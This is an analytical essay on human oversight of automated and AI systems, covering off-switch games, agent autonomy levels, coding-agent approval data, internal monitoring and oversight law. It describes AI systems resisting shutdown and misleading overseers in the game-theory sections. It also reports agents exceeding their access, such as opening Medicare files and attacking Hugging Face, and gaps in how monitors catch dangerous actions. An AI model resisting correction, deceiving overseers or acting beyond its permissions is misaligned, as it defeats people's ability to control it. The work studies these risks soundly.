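These games assume the machine has a sound model of the payoffs. Suppose the action in the worked example still succeeds 60% of the time, but because of a programming error the robot estimates the chance of success at 99%. It expects 9.8 from acting at once and 8.9 from waiting for a human who is right 90% of the time. So it acts and gets an average of 2, when waiting would have given an average of 5.

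Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, presents scenarios where errors in the machine's model of the reward remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of games that includes the off-switch game.) He thinks shutdown should rest on a weaker assumption, for instance that engineers have correctly built and verified one small module. Otherwise, the argument that the machine will defer is least reliable when its model is wrong, which is when people most need the off switch.

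The assumption of shared goals is even more important. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 whenever its action goes ahead, whatever the effect on the human. A fully informed overseer blocks 40% of its actions, which cuts the robot's average reward from 1 to 0.6, so the robot gains by bypassing the switch. It also gains by making bad actions look good, so the overseer can no longer trust its requests and explanations.

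Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an AI system might not defer even in the original game, because it might not value learning or might not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), a multi-step version, the human can't override the machine when it chooses to act without asking, so safety depends on the machine voluntarily submitting to oversight. If people doubt a machine's goals, they need an off switch and a source of information that it doesn't control, but the shared-payoff games don't show how to secure either.

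Repeated rounds can also remove a robot's reason to obey a shutdown order. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) describes a game of 100 rounds in which one action is worth −1 and another +1. The robot proposes the bad action first, and the human tells it to shut off. If the game had only one round, the robot would obey. With 99 rounds left, it does better by doing nothing this round and proposing the other action in the next. Freedman and Gleave restore obedience by letting the human say "wait" as well as "shut off". The human can then reject one proposal without ending the game, so an order to shut off means that no other action is worth trying.

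That repair still assumes people judge proposals correctly. Long plans are harder to judge than single steps, so a robot that expects more human errors has more reason to ignore an order. A designer could have it ask about one small step at a time, but it might interrupt someone before picking up each mug and rinsing each plate. If each request carries a penalty, the best policy usually includes some actions nobody has approved. In the worked example, a request with a penalty above 4 wouldn't be worth making even to a perfectly informed human.

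### Full information without an override

A person may instead have full information but no override. Their oversight then has no effect on the current action, though what they learn can still improve later decisions.

Suppose that 60% of machines gain 10 every day, the other 40% lose 10 every day, and nobody can stop a machine during the day. Over ten days, an owner who never learns the results makes an average of 20. An owner who sees the results averages 2 on the first day, stops using the machine if it is a bad one, and averages 6 on each of the other nine days, for a total of 56. An owner who had both the information and an override from the start would average 60 over the ten days.

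Information alone therefore recovers most of the benefit, but only because a bad machine stays bad. If every machine had good and bad days at random, yesterday's result would not help predict tomorrow's, and the informed owner would be back to 20. The owner also needs the authority to retire the machine, which amounts to an override on the next day's work. And if the first bad day destroys something irreplaceable, learning that the machine is bad does not undo the loss.

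Tong's warehouse operator can learn this way too, because she sees what happens even when the robot acts without asking. Suppose a grab goes normally but the rack is unstable afterwards. In Tong's figures, this outcome is twice as likely with a hazard as without one, so seeing it raises her estimate of the risk from 30% to 46%. That is above the 34% at which she would intervene, so the robot now has a reason to ask. But only 10% of hazardous grabs end with this mild warning, while in 70% the stack topples.

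Whether someone could have prevented a mistake also affects whether they deserve blame for it. On Sterz and colleagues' account, people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they had causal power, sufficient knowledge and self-control. Someone who watched a disaster on a perfect display but had no working controls would therefore not be responsible for failing to stop it. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports a drone oversight experiment in which people without a meaningful choice saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash than people with a meaningful choice did.

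They also felt less knowledgeable. This doesn't show that they knew less, but people who can't affect an outcome may have less reason to study it. If so, removing an override could reduce what people know even when the display stays the same.

An observer's information can still help establish who else was responsible. It might show that a manager knew about a fault and launched the machine anyway, or that a designer removed the stop button to save money. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility if each met the conditions. An employer can't make someone who has a screen but no controls responsible for what the machine does by calling them a "supervisor".

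## Where do today's AI agents fall in these bands?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to work towards a goal over many steps. Most agents have no fixed place on the NASA scale, because users can set the same product to ask permission before every command or let it work for an hour without asking.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify agents by the user's role. They define an agent's autonomy as how far its developers have designed it to operate without the user's involvement. At their five levels, from lowest to highest, the user is an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer.

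### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with one agent on one computer, changing only the user's role. In their example, the user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

A user acting as an *operator* does the planning and most of the work. The user searches the web and opens reports, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises a page on request and completes lines of code. The agent acts only when the user calls on it or accepts a suggestion.

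A *collaborator* shares the work. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks. The agent might read and summarise the reports while the user analyses the data. The user can see all of the agent's progress and take over any part of the work at any time.

As a *consultant*, the user gives advice while the agent leads. The agent asks which topics to explore further and whether its references look reliable. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to edit its work or take over.

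The agent consults an *approver* only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. It shows its plan without asking for comments, then chooses its own sources and datasets. It asks for a password when a website requires one, and confirms the format before writing the report.

An *observer* submits the request and receives a finished report. They can read a log of the agent's activity, but their only control is an emergency switch that shuts everything off.

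| User's role | Nearest NASA band | What the user can see | What the user can stop or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Human-primary | Nearly everything, since the user does most of the work | Everything |
| Collaborator | Shared | The agent's plan, work and progress | Any part, by editing it or taking over |
| Consultant | Shared for deciding, computer-primary for much of the acting | The plan and a running document | The agent's direction, by pausing it or requesting changes |
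| Approver | Computer-primary, except for actions that need approval | The plan and any requests for approval | The actions the agent asks about |
| Observer | Computer-primary | Activity logs | All activity at once |

### Where the roles and bands don't match

At level 8, the top of NASA's scale, the computer displays nothing and accepts no input, whereas the observer at the top of Feng and colleagues' scale still has a log and an off-switch. The log is closer to level 8 of Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level list, where the computer informs the person if asked.

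The off-switch gives less control than the override at NASA's act level 7. A flight controller with an override might replace the landing site and let the rest of the flight continue. An observer who dislikes one dataset has to end the whole job, and that won't undo anything the agent has already done. Feng and colleagues don't say how an observer would need to monitor the agent to know when to use the switch.

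The approver's agent asks permission only for actions that the user listed beforehand or that it considers consequential. It does everything else on its own, so act level 3 doesn't describe all of its behavior, though the name "approver" suggests that level. Feng and colleagues concede that an agent may struggle to tell which actions are consequential. If it fails to recognize one that the user didn't list, it acts without giving the user a chance to refuse.

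Even when the user is a collaborator, the agent often acts first, because it works on its tasks while the user is busy with others. The user may see a change only after the agent has made it. This resembles level 6 in the act column, although the user's part in planning belongs to the shared band. None of the five roles has a countdown after which the agent acts unless the user has objected, so NASA's act levels 4 and 5 have no clear counterpart.

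A larger difference is that the NASA bands rank how much information and control a human keeps, while the user in Feng and colleagues' five roles need not be human. In their example, a chatbot passes a medical question to a specialist agent and so becomes that agent's user. The chatbot could act as the specialist's collaborator at every step without any person taking part.

### Autonomy as a design choice

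Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult the user before each action, while a weak one can run unsupervised on a simple task. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and act on intentions, which depends partly on an agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator might run without supervision and still be unable to do much harm.

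Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examines how people use the company's Claude models, provides some evidence for their claim. Part of the study covers Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, and measures its turns, the periods when it works before stopping. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The increase was smooth, whereas one would expect jumps at each new model if capability alone determined how long people let the agent work. Most turns remained short, with a median of about 45 seconds, and the longest became somewhat shorter after mid-January.

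Claude Code originally asked the user to approve every command and file change. In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default on several plans. In this mode, an automated classifier, rather than the user, checks each action. The same model can run in either mode, but Anthropic moved the default on those plans from roughly act level 3 to roughly act level 6.

But Anthropic had commercial reasons to make that choice, and those reasons get stronger as tasks get longer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), which introduced the mode in March, says the problem with the old default was that users couldn't start a large task and walk away. Suppose an agent takes an action every 30 seconds for eight hours, and a person needs ten seconds to check each one. The person would get 960 requests and spend two hours and 40 minutes checking them. Someone running ten such agents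 would need nearly 27 hours to check eight hours of their work.

*Running auto mode in production*, another Anthropic article (Vorwerck, 2026), calls this kind of oversight the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or many run in parallel. Models are becoming able to take on such jobs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model can handle tasks that would take a skilled person at least 16 hours. The agent itself might finish them much sooner.

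Anthropic also reports that, at business customers that adopted auto mode, the people who use it deliver about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program). Those users may have been more productive already. Still, an AI developer that insists on human approval risks losing customers to one that doesn't. Human approval also slows work inside Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck there as Claude wrote more.

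Feng and colleagues are right that developers don't have to give a capable agent high autonomy. But the longer an agent can work unaided, the more time is lost by requiring it to get approval.

Their proposed test of autonomy also mixes the two. An evaluator would first run the agent with no user, then gradually increase user involvement until the agent passed a set accuracy threshold. The amount of involvement it needed would determine its level of autonomy. But an agent might fail alone because its developer made it wait for permission, or because it wasn't good enough at the task. These problems need different fixes, and an evaluator couldn't tell from the final level which one the agent had.

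Feng and colleagues propose that third parties issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. Developers would have to renew a certificate after changing the agent's tools or environment. A certificate would mean little unless it also restricted what users can change, because users often choose more autonomy than the default gives them.

### How people supervise a coding agent

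Anthropic's February 2026 study found that experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions individually but interrupt it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. In the terms used earlier, these users moved from being in the loop to being on it. This explanation is plausible, but interruptions are an imperfect measure of oversight. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), but they also did so because Claude was slow or excessive (17%) or because they already had enough help (7%). If the same proportions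 hold for experienced users, they interrupt to provide context or corrections in only about 3% of turns.

People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from the start. Someone who likes working with an unsupervised agent has more reason to keep using one, so the figures don't prove that experience changes how a given person works.

People can also oversee an agent through the questions it asks. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. These questions are useful if they come at the right moments. Timing also matters in the off-switch games, where the outcome depends heavily on when the machine consults the human. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop when it should.

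The study also covers other companies' agents that use Claude through Anthropic's programming interface. People appeared to have some involvement in 87% of these agents' tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. (A tool call is one use of a tool, such as running a program.) This may be because complex tasks have more steps to approve and perhaps more experienced users. The drop is still awkward for oversight, because people are less involved in the work where mistakes may be hardest to spot.

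73% of the tool calls appeared to have some form of human involvement, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. But Claude made these classifications, and manual checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats the estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, though it also can't see any review its customers do later.

The NASA scale was designed to show how autonomy differs between functions, which a single percentage hides. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished. They made only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. On the NASA scale, the typical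 user's planning falls roughly in the shared band, while execution leans heavily towards the computer.

The balance affects how much the agent does between instructions. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. Each instruction from an expert in the subject led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. An expert may therefore have more to check, but probably also has a better chance of recognising a mistake.

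In all of these sessions, a person gave instructions as the work went on. The analysis leaves out automated use of Claude Code, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of the tool's activity and which presumably involves people less.

### What a click of approval is worth

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic thinks this suggests that many users click without reading. But most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all requests, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

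Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. People may have stronger preferences about plans, and a plan is often easier to understand than a line of code. The rejection rate is consistent with users making most planning decisions themselves, and it suggests that approval is more useful for some functions than others.

Anthropic's experiment on dangerous commands is better evidence about individual approvals. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew that researchers were evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would run even if the tester approved the request.

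The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the danger, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

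Requiring approval from both a person and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. If people had spotted the 116 commands the classifier missed at the same rate as dangerous commands in general, they would have caught about 16. The commands the classifier missed were apparently hard for people to spot too.

Fatigue seems to explain part of the problem. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate didn't change. This resembles the monitoring problem Bainbridge described, except that the testers had to press a button every time and still stopped paying attention.

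The experiment may make people look worse than they are. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the test. Even so, the gap is very large, and the testers' initial 17% was poor given that they weren't yet tired.

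Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. An AI model graded the harm.

The programmer Simon Willison accepts that asking people to approve every few steps won't keep them safe. But Willison (2026) points out that the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous actions, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He worries most about malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. In Feng and colleagues' terms, Willison wants to limit the agent's agency instead of relying on someone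 to supervise its autonomy.

Many users were already skipping some or all approvals. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run automatically. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Auto mode adds a check for those users, but for someone who did read each request, it replaces a human decision with a machine's.

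Auto mode still returns some decisions to the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. On 22 October 2026, the company announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The experiment covered only Claude Code, so its figures may not apply to people using the other apps.

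### What it means for Claude to "lead" research

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure is based on a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without a human in the loop.

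At AL3, AI "collaborates" and can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, work out what to do, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

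The definition of "leads" doesn't determine which band applies, though the word suggests the computer-primary band. A human who supervises might approve each change before it takes effect (act level 3) or read about it afterwards (act level 6). The index measures how much of the work AI does, but not what people can see of it or when they can stop it.

The ratings also have a weakness, since Anthropic used its own models to make them from internal records such as Slack messages. A model might overestimate how much of the work another copy did, or miss a human contribution that nobody wrote down. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-produced work.

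METR (2026) gives an earlier reason for caution about Anthropic's measurements of itself. It reviewed the assessment of automated research in the company's February risk report and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. METR criticised the size and wording of a staff survey, among other things. That survey was separate from the new index, so its faults don't show that 26% is wrong. Modest errors also wouldn't remove the rise from below 1%, provided Anthropic rated both months in the same way.

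Anthropic's figures on monitoring are a better guide to oversight than the 26% figure. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it ran, usually within seconds. According to Mint, the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total.

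A second system reviews the agents' activity afterwards. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach people. So another machine holds the veto over most actions, and people depend on a chain of automated judgements to select what deserves their attention. This resembles NASA's act level 7, where the computer reports an action only when the context requires it.

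Someone can carefully study 50 cases a week, but not 100,000. However, people can't tell from those 50 how many serious cases the filters missed. To estimate that, they would also need to inspect a random sample of the transcripts the system did not flag.

### The level as designed and the level in practice

An agent's design determines what its overseers can see and stop, but the agent may in practice operate at a higher level of autonomy if they aren't paying attention. For example, when a user approves a dangerous command without reading it, the agent proceeds much as it would if it didn't need approval.

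Users may also misunderstand their own role, and a takeover button doesn't help someone who thinks the agent will manage by itself. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misjudged when a human needed to take over. Some also hesitated to give an agent instructions because they didn't know how far it would go.

Developers can lose track of their agents too. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. SBS News reported in *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) that the company didn't learn of this until August.

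Another case came to light faster. Agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on 11–13 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI, which was running the agents, knew they were responsible. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, a week after it ended.

OpenAI could presumably have shut down its agents at any point in either case, but it had no particular reason to until it knew what they had done. For those actions, the company was in much the same position as a crew at NASA's level 8. Even a complete log would not have helped until somebody read and understood it. By August, OpenAI could take steps to prevent a repeat, but it couldn't undo the opening of the Medicare files.

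These two delays don't show how long such discoveries usually take, because both come from incidents that somebody eventually found. For any incident that remains undiscovered, the delay is still growing. Neither case is typical of ordinary use, since most people's agents edit files or look things up.

The incidents led OpenAI to take back some control. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after discovering the Hugging Face intrusion. Axios (2026) put the pause at two weeks in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Like the observer's emergency switch in Feng and colleagues' scheme, a pause stops further harm from the work it covers. But once the work resumes, people will be no quicker to notice a bad action unless the monitoring has improved.

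Monitoring sequences of actions could help with that, because a check on one action at a time can miss a plan whose individual steps all look ordinary. Mint reports that Anthropic intends its monitoring to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, as well as immediate threats. Developers also report that a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what it does, which makes records of its actions more important.

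Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company. Ghaffary reports that their access to internal processes, systems and data would be comparable to employees'. This would give more people the information they need to question the company's account of its agents. It wouldn't by itself give them the power to stop an agent. With 30,000 agents running at once, they too would have to rely on automated systems to choose which ones to examine.

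## What do laws and standards require people to see and be able to stop?

Most rules on automation rule out something close to the top of the NASA scale and let designers choose among the levels below. This is true of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, NASA's requirements for spacecraft that carry people, the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, and the International Maritime Organization's code for autonomous ships. None of the four refers to NASA's eight levels, so the last column of the table is an interpretation.

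| Rule | Who must have the information and control | What they must be able to see | What they must be able to stop | NASA levels excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | People whom the organisation using the system assigns to oversee it | The system's limits, how it is operating, and enough to interpret its output | Any single output, and the system as a whole | Level 8 for all functions and probably observe 7; act 4 to 8 for remote biometric identification |
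| NASA human-rating | The crew, and people on the ground for some functions | Where the vehicle is, its condition and what it is doing, if this serves the mission or safety | High-level automation, including automatic aborts; the flight path | Act 8 and probably observe 7 and 8, outside the exceptions |
| Directive 3000.09 | Commanders and trained operators | The weapon's status, and which actions are theirs and which are the system's | System functions; also attacks in progress, if the weapon is "operator-supervised" | Observe 8; act 8 for operator-supervised weapons |
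| Autonomous ships code | The ship's master, on board or ashore | Enough to know when to intervene (implied) | The ship's operation, whenever necessary | Act 8, and by implication observe 8 |

### High-risk AI in the European Union

The AI Act's oversight rules cover high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses claims for public benefits. The company that makes such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse any output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state".

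Article 14 doesn't generally require approval or a veto. If a recruitment program rejects an applicant, the rejection can apparently take effect at once, as long as a recruiter can see it and reverse it. That is act level 6, and by the time the recruiter looks, somebody else may have the job. (EU data protection law separately restricts some fully automated decisions about people.)

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, which limits the system to act level 3. But EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate for policing, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to someone being detained.

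The requirement to give people each of these abilities applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". A manufacturer could argue that a stop button makes no sense for a safety function that works in milliseconds, much as Shneiderman exempts airbags. The phrase is reasonable, but it means the exclusions in the table are not absolute.

Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU postponed it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amending regulation was published on 24 July and entered into force three days later. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The delay is partly meant to give companies technical standards to work from first. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence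 adopted*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, says the amendment keeps the Act's approach and mainly changes deadlines and supervision. As of December 2026, the oversight duties therefore appear unchanged, but no company has to meet them yet.

The Act also leaves most aviation and marine equipment to those sectors' own rules, which is why EASA has separate classes for aviation. It excludes systems for purely military use.

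### Crewed spacecraft

NASA "human-rates" a spacecraft when it certifies the craft as safe to carry people. *Human-Rating Requirements for Space Systems* (2017) requires that the crew be able to monitor, operate and control a system if that ability is necessary for the mission, or would prevent a catastrophe or an abort. The crew doesn't need a separate control for every part. A throttle, for example, gives them control over thrust by moving together all the valves that feed an engine, which nobody could work individually by hand. A standards catalogue listed the 2017 version of the requirements as current in mid-2026.

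The crew must also be able to override high-level automation, including an automatic abort, unless switching to manual control would cause a catastrophe. They must be able to fly the spacecraft by hand, except during ascent through the atmosphere if the vehicle is so close to its structural and heat limits that manual control would bring no benefit.

Under NASA's explanation of manual control, a crew that can only choose among options offered by the guidance computer doesn't have manual control. In the earlier landing-site example, a crew that saw only Morón and Zaragoza could pick either, but to have manual control they would also need a way to fly elsewhere.

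NASA also requires the computer to be able to act alone. Its software engineering handbook explains that a crewed system must keep the crew alive without help from them or from the ground, and that designers should consider a crew that is absent or incapacitated. A crew that is awake must still be able to take over, which supports the earlier argument that a machine can gain independence without the human losing the override.

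### Autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) instead classifies weapons mainly by who picks the target. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected. The computer may find possible targets, rank them and even decide when to fire. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a selected target, but a model of tank doesn't. This corresponds to act level 3 for choosing the target, though the level could be much higher for deciding when to fire.

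An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further intervention once someone activates it. Some are "operator-supervised", meaning operators can intervene and end an attack before it does unacceptable damage. Requiring that the operator can intervene in time is stronger than NASA's act level 6, where the override may come too late to help.

The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and interfaces with clear feedback on status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It doesn't require an operator to supervise every autonomous weapon. A missile that nobody can recall after launch could satisfy the directive if people exercised their judgement beforehand, as Roorda proposed. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington research institute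 CSIS, notes that the original 2012 directive did not require a human in the loop and never used the phrase. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the 2023 text did not radically change the policy, and called it inadequate for the ethical, legal and security risks.

The directive mostly requires reviews for high levels of autonomy rather than excluding them. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. They check, among other things, that the weapon can finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will break off or ask an operator if it can't.

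The review has several gaps. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as the weapons select and engage only materiel targets, such as incoming missiles. This exemption would probably cover a battery like the Patriots of 2003 in automatic mode, whose operators have about 15 seconds to object. The exemption is understandable because such attacks leave little time, but that is also when operators are least able to catch a mistake. The directive doesn't apply at all to cyber weapons or mines, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for an urgent military need.

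The directive also defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". A gunner with one weapon and someone watching 200 drones could both qualify, though they could hardly exercise the same judgement over each attack.

The 2023 directive may no longer be current. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The update was still pending when Just Security argued that the directive needed tighter definitions rather than an overhaul, because people routinely confuse "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" weapons.

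### Autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has moved more slowly. Under the timetable it set in 2025, a voluntary code was due in May 2026 and a mandatory one by July 2030, to take effect on 1 January 2032. On that timetable, no ship is required to follow the code in December 2026.

IMO members drafting a code for autonomous ships agreed that every such ship should have a human master, whatever its level of autonomy. The master need not be on board but should have the means to intervene when necessary. Under the draft, each ship should also have defined operating conditions and fallback states, such as stopping or anchoring, for when it can't stay within those conditions.

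The fallback matters because a master ashore depends on a radio link. If the link fails, the master loses both information and override, and the ship has to operate without the master. Even with a working link, the master needs enough warning to act. A right to intervene with no minimum warning time would allow a ship to alert its master only ten seconds before a collision. Under Rødseth and Wennersberg's condition, the automation must be able to predict further ahead than the operator takes to respond. This would give inspectors a way to check whether the master has "means to intervene".

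### An override that exists and an override that works

Most legal requirements are clear about the stop button but vague about the person who must use it. An inspector can see whether a machine has a stop button and press it to check that the machine stops. But to find out whether the override works as a safeguard, the inspector has to test whether a typical overseer, on a typical shift, presses the button in time when the machine makes a typical mistake.

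NASA comes closest to testing both information and override for manual flying. It requires a spacecraft under manual control to earn a rating of 1 to 3 on the Cooper-Harper scale, the test pilots' form that inspired Proud and colleagues' questionnaire. A spacecraft would fail if its hand controller could move it but made it almost impossible to fly. The test shows that a pilot can fly well after deciding to take over, but not that the pilot will recognise when to do so.

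The Pentagon's directive requires officials to verify, before a system is fielded, that its interfaces and training "have been demonstrated to allow" appropriate human judgement. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively". Neither sets a pass mark. A coding agent that asked permission for every command would seem to meet Article 14's requirement for control, yet in Anthropic's experiment people refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands.

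Records can create a similar problem. A commenter under *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, notes that most current tools can show that an override was recorded but not that the action was still reversible at the time. If a bank's software sends a payment at 10:03 and an employee overrides it at 10:05, the log shows an override even though the money had already left the bank.

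European standards bodies have been drafting a standard, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight, to help companies comply with the AI Act. How useful it is for this will depend on whether it includes tests of people as well as product features.

Car regulations are already more exact. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver's help. If such a car signals the driver to take over and gets no response, it must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. Since July 2026, all new cars in the EU have also had to warn drivers who look away from the road for too long, or about 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more. Such a warning might have made the operator in the Tempe crash look up about a second earlier.

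These numbers make part of oversight measurable. Of the four chances to correct a mistake, they concern noticing and responding in time. A camera can detect that a driver's eyes are on the road, but not whether the driver has recognised a dark shape as a person.

### The criticism that oversight rules make faulty systems acceptable

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to do things that evidence suggests people can't do well, such as spotting an algorithm's errors. The policies then give governments a reason to use faulty or controversial algorithms, because a human is supposedly there to correct them.

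Suppose a benefits agency will accept at most 100 wrongly rejected claims a year and is considering software that would wrongly reject 1,000. It approves the software because it assumes its staff will catch 90% of the errors. If they catch only 14%, about the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, 860 people a year lose benefits they should have received. Once the software is running, staff review is better than none, since it catches 140 errors a year. But if the agency hadn't counted on that review, it would have rejected the software, and none of these errors would have occurred.

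This argument is strongest when the agency could have chosen not to use the software. It is weaker if the alternative is an even worse system, or overworked officials who already reject 2,000 valid claims. Green wants agencies to stop relying on oversight that nobody has shown to work, but he doesn't conclude that they should remove people from decisions.

The AI Act's treatment of automation bias illustrates his concern. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), argue that this puts too little weight on design and working conditions, which also cause the bias. For example, an overseer who knows about automation bias can still approve a request without reading it after handling hundreds that day.

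### The nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish makes a related criticism in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame in the same way, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her cases include the Three Mile Island accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

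The Tempe crash partly fits this pattern. In 2019, a prosecutor decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The safety operator was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. She was partly to blame, but the accident investigators had also faulted Uber, and only she was prosecuted.

Oversight rules require an organisation to name someone as responsible for catching mistakes. That could make it more common for organisations to blame someone who doesn't meet Sterz and colleagues' conditions for deserving blame.

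Some rules also place duties on the organisation. Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Pentagon's directive requires the armed services to certify that operators have had suitable training. Under the AI Act, a company that puts an untrained temporary worker in charge of a high-risk system's stop button has broken the rule even if nothing goes wrong.

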